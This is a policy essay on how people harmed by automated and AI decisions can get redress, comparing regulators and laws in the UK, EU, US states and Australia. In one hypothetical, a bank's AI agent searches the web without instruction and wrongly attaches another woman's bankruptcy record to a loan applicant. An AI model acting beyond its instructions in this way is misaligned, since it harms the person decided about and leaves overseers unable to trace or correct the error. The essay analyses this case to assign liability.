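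A litigation funder could take on all the costs in return for 35% of the damages. It would expect to receive £840,000 and spend £800,000. Each customer would get £260 if the claim succeeded and lose nothing if it failed.

The claim breaks even at about 3,300 customers, so its funding depends on how people join. If they have to opt in and only 5% do, there will be 500 claimants, too few to attract a funder. An opt-out claim includes everyone affected who does not withdraw. The UK allows such claims in competition law, but in 2021 its Supreme Court blocked one against Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users, because the claim sought damages for misused data without proof of each person's loss.

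The EU's Representative Actions Directive lets approved organisations sue on behalf of groups of consumers, including under the AI Act. But a job applicant or benefits claimant probably doesn't count as a consumer under the directive. Group claims can also benefit lawyers and funders more than their clients, and a settlement may pay people too little, as two Robodebt victims argued the first Robodebt settlement did. A judge therefore has to check the terms of a settlement.

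### Would an AI ombudsman help?

Decision Marketing's *Govt warned AI ‘light touch’ will cause weighty issues* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed an AI ombudsman in 2023, modelled on those for finance and energy. It would settle disputes without a court, direct people to the right regulator and tell the government which harms recur. A free service would suit losses such as the applicant's £400, and staff who saw 50 similar complaints could spot a fault that no single complainant would.

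The government replied that people could already obtain information about automated decisions and challenge them, but those rights are hard to use without help. A better objection to a new body is that the Financial Ombudsman Service already has expertise in lending, and adding another body could leave people unsure where to go. Complaints would also have to be sorted by whether the software counted as AI, which the claimant usually doesn't know and which should not affect the remedy.

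Giving existing ombudsmen a shared technical team would make more sense than creating a new service, except in areas that no ombudsman covers, such as recruitment. An ombudsman's powers matter more than its name. Finland's data protection ombudsman, which is really a regulator, ordered the police to notify people whose images they had run through Clearview AI's face recognition and to have the data erased. An ombudsman that can only recommend a payment might be ignored, as the Dutch one was in 2017.

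### Who should have to prove what?

Xenidis wants the law to ease claimants' burden of proof further, because defendants have the records. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute worried in 2023 that the UK's plans to loosen the rules on automated decisions would instead leave individuals to prove that something had gone wrong.

Companies can reasonably object that if every rejection created a presumption of discrimination, they would settle weak claims to avoid the cost of a trial. An employer that rejects 99 of 100 applicants could face 99 claims, most of them unfounded. Smaller employers might struggle to defend even a fair system.

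A narrower rule would answer most of this objection. The organisation would have to disclose whether software scored the person, what the score was and how the software treated comparable groups. If the organisation had not kept those records, or refused to produce them, the court would presume the facts the records should have shown. An employer with good records would then face little risk from an unfounded claim. In a case like Mobley's, applicants would not have to prove that software had scored them, which only the supplier and the employers could know.

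### Correcting similar cases automatically

An automatic correction rule would require an organisation to look for other cases of an error and repair them without waiting for complaints. The bank would reassess the affected customers and offer to pay their losses. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already make financial firms review past cases and compensate customers in this way.

Under British benefits law, by contrast, when a higher court or tribunal finds that the department has misread the law, other claimants can generally benefit only from the date of that ruling. The rule protects public budgets from large unexpected bills, but it makes these claimants bear the cost of the state's earlier mistake because someone else appealed first.

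One objection to automatic correction is its cost, and another is that organisations need to be able to close old cases at some point. A time limit of, say, six years would partly address both. It is also hard to decide which cases are similar. A computer could have recalculated every Robodebt debt that was based on averaged income, but it can't determine which of 5,000 job applicants a fair recruiter would have hired. Some people also gain from an error, and a correction should not take money from those who relied on the error in good faith.

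The most serious objection to the rule is that it could make organisations less honest. If admitting one £400 mistake exposes the bank to a £4 million bill, its staff may fight a complaint they would otherwise have settled. The duty would therefore have to cover settled complaints as well as court rulings, and the penalty for concealing a fault would have to be larger than for reporting it. Where a computer can recalculate the loss, the organisation should compensate people without requiring them to apply. In other cases it should at least write to those affected to explain what went wrong, since many won't know they have grounds for complaint.

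## Who enforces the rules, and whom do they leave unprotected?

A bank that finds one wrongly recorded payment may not look for others unless somebody can make it. In the UK, at least 13 regulators have responsibilities that involve AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Who can act depends on what went wrong and in which industry.

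### How Britain divides the work

The Information Commission enforces data protection law in every industry. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) is the equality regulator for Great Britain. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that its remit covers both the Equality Act and the Human Rights Act. Other regulators supervise particular industries, as the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does with lenders.

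The loan applicant is fairly well protected. The Information Commission can deal with the inaccurate record, the FCA supervises the bank, and the EHRC could get involved if the bank's model disadvantaged an ethnic group. If similar software had rejected her for a job, no equivalent of the FCA would supervise the employer. According to Computer Weekly, the Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2023 that nobody comprehensively monitored recruitment and employment practices, and that no regulator directly oversaw many activities of central government departments. A British scheme like Robodebt would be among those activities.

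A regulator with the right powers may still lack the money to use them. Stephenson told the committee that the EHRC's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which amounts to a 35% cut after inflation. The budget works out at about 25p a year for each person in Great Britain and has to cover all of the EHRC's work, not just algorithms.

Even in finance, people disagree about whether the regulators do enough. HFW's *AI in financial services* reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded in January 2026 that they did not, and that this exposed the public to harm. The regulators denied that they were waiting to see what happened and said that existing rules already applied to AI, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject Treasury Committee's claims on wait and see approach to AI* (2026). The rules do apply to a bank's credit model, but that does not show that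 anyone has examined such a model.

Regulators also have less power over the supplier than over the bank. The FCA can tell the bank to stop using a model, but it does not normally supervise the firm that built the model. The Treasury can place suppliers under financial regulators' oversight if the whole financial system depends on them, but in April 2026 it was still gathering evidence on which suppliers to choose. A small credit-modelling firm would probably not qualify, even if its mistake affected customers at 40 banks.

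### What the Joint Committee found

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings before it reported on 14 September 2026. It found the law "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate regulation. People can therefore suffer harm and have nowhere to seek redress.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) attributes much of the problem to British rules that take effect mainly when somebody uses a system, which puts the responsibility on deployers. Regulators cannot test a system before its release or block its release if they consider the risk unacceptable. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has no statutory power and depends on developers' cooperation.

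The committee wants an AI Act that would give everyone in the supply chain duties based on their role and the seriousness of the risk. In the loan example, the software firm would have to look for foreseeable harm when designing the model, and the bank when choosing the cut-off. A new independent regulator would receive complaints, issue codes of practice and punish violations. The report's 20 recommendations also include a ban on software that infers people's emotions (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*).

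The boldest proposal for decisions about people would require anyone supplying or using a system that poses a high risk to human rights to get approval first. The EU lets most suppliers of hiring and credit software assess themselves, so Britain would move from weaker controls than the EU's to stricter ones. But somebody would have to judge the applications, and the government concluded in 2025 that the British market for AI assurance was too immature for certification. Approval would have to start with a few widely used systems, or applicants would face long delays or the checks would become a formality.

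The definition of AI could also limit the proposal. The committee broadly describes AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Robodebt's program did not learn, so an Act built on that description could exclude similar schemes, as the EU's Act probably does, although British data protection law does not.

### The government's position

In July 2024 the government promised legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but more than two years later it had not introduced a bill. Even if it had, the bill might have done little for job applicants or benefits claimants. A witness told the Joint Committee in October 2025 that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to a UK Parliament transcript.

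For other AI, ministers have consistently preferred to rely on existing regulators. In a written answer in September 2025, the government argued that most systems "should be regulated at the point of use" (UK Parliament, 2025), an approach the committee later criticised. In another parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) pointed to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum as a way for regulators to work together. Its four members are the data protection, financial conduct, communications and competition regulators. The EHRC is not a member, although discrimination is among the main risks of these systems.

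After a change of prime minister in the summer, Narayan (2026), by then minister for AI, wrote to another committee on 23 September that the government was still considering "the full range of potential interventions". The government's reply to the Joint Committee was due on 14 November. Three days after that deadline, ten campaigners and academics wrote to the prime minister to complain that it had not appeared. The digital-rights group Open Rights Group later posted their letter as *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026). The government replied on 20 November and stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

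On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that international principles should come before a British AI bill. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's four aims: people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers are open about risks, independent experts can check how developers manage them, and AI serves good purposes.

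This order makes sense for the danger that worries Burnham most, AI that improves itself without human direction. No country can prevent that alone. But a company in Leeds that rejects applicants without giving reasons is a domestic problem, and parliament could deal with it without waiting for the G20. The compact's aims of openness and outside checks concern developers, and would not give a rejected applicant a reason, a review or compensation.

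The Joint Committee may have made this delay easier by asking for one bill to cover everything. Its proposed bans extend to artificial superintelligence that could escape human control. Banning it is far more contentious than imposing a duty to explain a refusal. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, most of them about powerful models. One gap is inadequate liability and redress. By contrast with the Joint Committee, the Commons committee recommends separate but connected measures. These include a framework of digital rights with remedies, which parliament could pass before it settled what to do about the most powerful models.

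### The code of practice and AI agents

Since 12 May 2026, Britain's data protection regulator has had a legal duty to write a code of practice on personal data in AI and automated decisions, according to Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force*. The code does not depend on an AI bill. Courts must take such a code into account where it is relevant, but breaching it is not in itself unlawful.

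The ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) says that the regulator's draft guidance on automated decisions will form the basis for parts of the code. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* notes that the draft expects organisations to give people information about the actual outcome of their case, not repeat a privacy notice. If the code keeps this position on reasons, it could help the loan applicant. A draft code had no timetable in April, according to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*, and the regulator was still preparing it in August. Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) warns companies that use AI tools not to assume that the code concerns only developers.

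The regulator also has to decide how the law applies to AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through a series of steps and can work with other agents. The ICO (2026) promised separate guidance on them in May, and its successor issued a call for evidence in October.

Suppose the bank tells an agent to process the woman's application. The agent requests her payment history from a credit agency's agent and her income from a payroll company's agent. It notices a gap in her address history, searches the web without being told to, and finds a bankruptcy record for another woman with the same name. The bank refuses the loan.

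The software cannot owe anyone compensation because it has no legal personality. Under data protection law, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data is responsible. The bank chose the purpose and gave the agent access to the web, so the bank would probably be responsible for the search even though nobody there ordered it. The credit agency would be responsible for errors in its records. The agent's developer might owe the applicant nothing if it only supplied the software, although it was best placed to stop the agent from mistaking one person for another.

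Proving where the error came from is harder. A human reviewer might see only "adverse public record found", and the applicant might see even less. Unless the bank logs each request, source and intermediate conclusion, nobody can tell whether the bank's agent, the credit agency or the payroll company made the error. The regulator could require such logs in its code. It could also state that approving an agent's final recommendation is not meaningful involvement if the reviewer cannot see how the agent reached it.

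### The American states under federal pressure

American states rely heavily on their attorneys general, their chief legal officers, to enforce these rules. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's new law, so a wrongly rejected applicant cannot sue under it. The same is true of a Texas law in force since January 2026. It bans the use of AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results are not enough on their own to prove intent.

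An attorney general can achieve a good deal under older laws. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a settlement that required Earnest Operations, a student-loan company, to pay $2.5 million and change how it tests and supervises its models. The state alleged that the company had not tested its lending model for discrimination, and that the model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at an applicant's college. Because the company settled, no court tested the allegations. The case still shows that an investigator can demand evidence about a whole group of borrowers that no single borrower could obtain.

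But an attorney general's office has to choose a few cases from across consumer protection, and its priorities may change after an election. In Illinois, civil rights law has covered employers' use of AI that has a discriminatory effect since January 2026, and victims can themselves file a complaint with a state agency and eventually sue. An applicant there still has to find out that the software treated her unfairly, but her case can continue even if officials are too busy to pursue it.

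The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list those it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. He gave Colorado's 2024 Act as an example, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results.

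Only Congress or a court can override a state law, but an executive order can make it harder for a state to keep one. Four months after the order, the Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, and within weeks the state had replaced the Act with a weaker one. Federal pressure was probably only part of the reason, because local businesses had long opposed the Act and Colorado had postponed it before the order. The order also called for a proposal that Congress override state AI laws, except those on states' own use of AI. If Congress adopted that proposal, a state could keep strict rules for its welfare agency while losing those for private employers.

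### The EU's national authorities

The EU passes common rules but leaves most of the enforcement to its 27 member states. They had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that will enforce the AI Act, and many missed the deadline. This delay was one reason legislators postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027.

Countries have organised enforcement differently. Spain created a dedicated agency for AI in 2023. Ireland named 15 existing bodies in September 2025 and planned a central office to coordinate them. Under the Act, a country's financial supervisor will normally oversee the AI its banks use for lending, while another authority may oversee hiring software. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, will be able to obtain documents about high-risk systems and ask for a technical test if the documents are not enough to establish discrimination.

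A government can name an authority without hiring anybody, so the number of authorities a country has named is a poor measure of enforcement. The Act requires member states to give their authorities enough money, technical equipment and expert staff, and to report on those resources every two years. Experience with the GDPR is a reason for caution. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed staff of data protection authorities in all 27 countries and reported in 2024 that many authorities lacked the people and money for their existing work. Several of them will now have duties under the AI Act too. The case against Uber took about six years even though, according to the regulator, no human took part in the decisions.

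### Five places compared

The table compares the main rules on data and automated decisions against the six requirements for a trustworthy decision. It leaves out general discrimination law and administrative law, which apply in all five places. "Now" means binding in early December 2026, "later" means a law has set a future starting date, and "voluntary" covers guidance and internal policies that outsiders cannot enforce.

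| Requirement | EU | UK | Colorado | New York City | Australia (federal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis and sound method | Data rules now; method later | Data rules now; method voluntary | Absent | Absent | Data rules now; method voluntary |
| Testing | Risk assessment now; error tests later | Risk assessment now; error tests voluntary | Absent | Now, for hiring | Voluntary |
| Independent check | Absent for most systems | Voluntary | Absent | Now, for hiring | Absent |
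| Human review | Now, if solely automated | Now, if solely automated | Later, if commercially reasonable | Absent | Absent |
| Notice and reasons | Now, if solely automated; other high-risk uses later | Now, if solely automated | Later | Notice now; reasons absent | General notice later; reasons absent |
| Redress | Now, for breaches of data law | Now, for breaches of data law | Correction of data later; compensation absent | Absent | Now, for breaches of privacy law |
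| Main enforcer | Data protection and AI Act authorities | Information Commission | Attorney general | Consumer and Worker Protection | Information Commissioner |

Some of these protections are weaker than the entries suggest. New York City is the only place with a binding independent check, but most employers in the Cornell study had published no audit. Colorado's duties start on 1 January 2027, but a court order may keep the attorney general from enforcing them. Benefits claimants in Australia have more protection than its entry suggests because they can appeal to a tribunal under general law, although such appeals did not stop Robodebt. The bill before Australia's parliament would add human review and audits for government decisions.

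### Whom the rules miss

Rules that cover only solely automated decisions exclude many people. A rejected job applicant in London may have no right to a review if a recruiter properly considered the software's score, even if the score was wrong and the recruiter followed it. When the rules do apply, they often depend on the applicant to object.

Decisions about places or groups may give nobody a right to object. Suppose software recommends closing a job centre because people in the area miss many appointments. It uses only totals, so it cannot show that they miss appointments because the bus is unreliable. After the closure, 4,000 claimants have to travel an hour further, and some lose benefits because they arrive late. The software made no decision about any of them individually, so they have no score or refusal to challenge. A resident could ask a court to review the closure, at considerable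 cost. The Joint Committee's proposed duty of disclosure would help because it covers systems with significant effects on groups and communities as well as individuals.

Other people lose protection because of the kind of organisation they deal with. Colorado exempts insurance and most health care, and Australia's privacy law exempts most small businesses. Each exemption has a reason, such as avoiding duplicate rules, but the people affected rarely know which one applies.

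Migrants often have the most to lose and are the least able to complain. In their letter, the campaigners say that officials use software in decisions about asylum seekers without proper scrutiny. British law also lets the Home Office withhold personal data if disclosure would harm immigration control. An asylum seeker may therefore be unable to see the record behind a refusal, while someone refused a €10 phone contract in Vienna can demand an explanation.

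### One regulator or several?

Suppose the software firm sells its model to banks, letting agents and employers, and the model misreads a common type of payment record. The FCA might hear from borrowers, but tenants and job applicants have no equivalent regulator. Their complaints would look unrelated, but a single regulator could connect them, examine the model once and order the firm to fix it for every customer. It could also cover recruitment and central government, which the present arrangement largely misses. People would know where to complain, and scarce technical staff could move where the problems were.

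Opponents of a single AI regulator argue that AI is too varied for one body to oversee. Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, told the House of Lords in June 2026 that existing regulators should apply common principles instead (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A government advisory committee on standards in public life took a similar view in 2020 because a new regulator "would inevitably overlap" with those already responsible for each sector, according to Legal Futures' *Standards committee backs AI “regulatory assurance body”*. The FCA, for example, has to decide whether a bank treats its customers fairly, whatever software the bank uses. If an AI regulator also judged a bank's refusal of a customer, the two regulators might reach different conclusions, and the bank could exploit the disagreement.

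The regulators who appeared before the Joint Committee also preferred a coordinating body to a super-regulator. They have an interest in keeping their own powers, but they know their industries. A new body would need several years to hire staff and would probably take many of them from the regulators it was supposed to help.

But coordination alone has a poor record. The 2020 committee wanted a central body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, to advise regulators and identify gaps, and the government intended to give it a statutory basis. It never did, and the centre became a unit inside a government department. Six years later the Joint Committee found that there was still no central body.

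The stronger case is for a new regulator with a limited job. The FCA and other sector regulators would keep responsibility for decisions in their industries. The new body would take complaints in areas that nobody supervises, lend technical staff to the other regulators, and have the power to make suppliers provide information and fix their systems. It should cover automated decisions, including those that use fixed rules, so that a company could not escape oversight by arguing that its software is not AI. The Joint Committee's proposal is compatible with this division, since the committee asked for a central oversight body but did not ask to abolish the others. The EHRC would need more money under any arrangement, because even if a technical team measures a gap between ethnic groups, somebody still has to bring the discrimination case.
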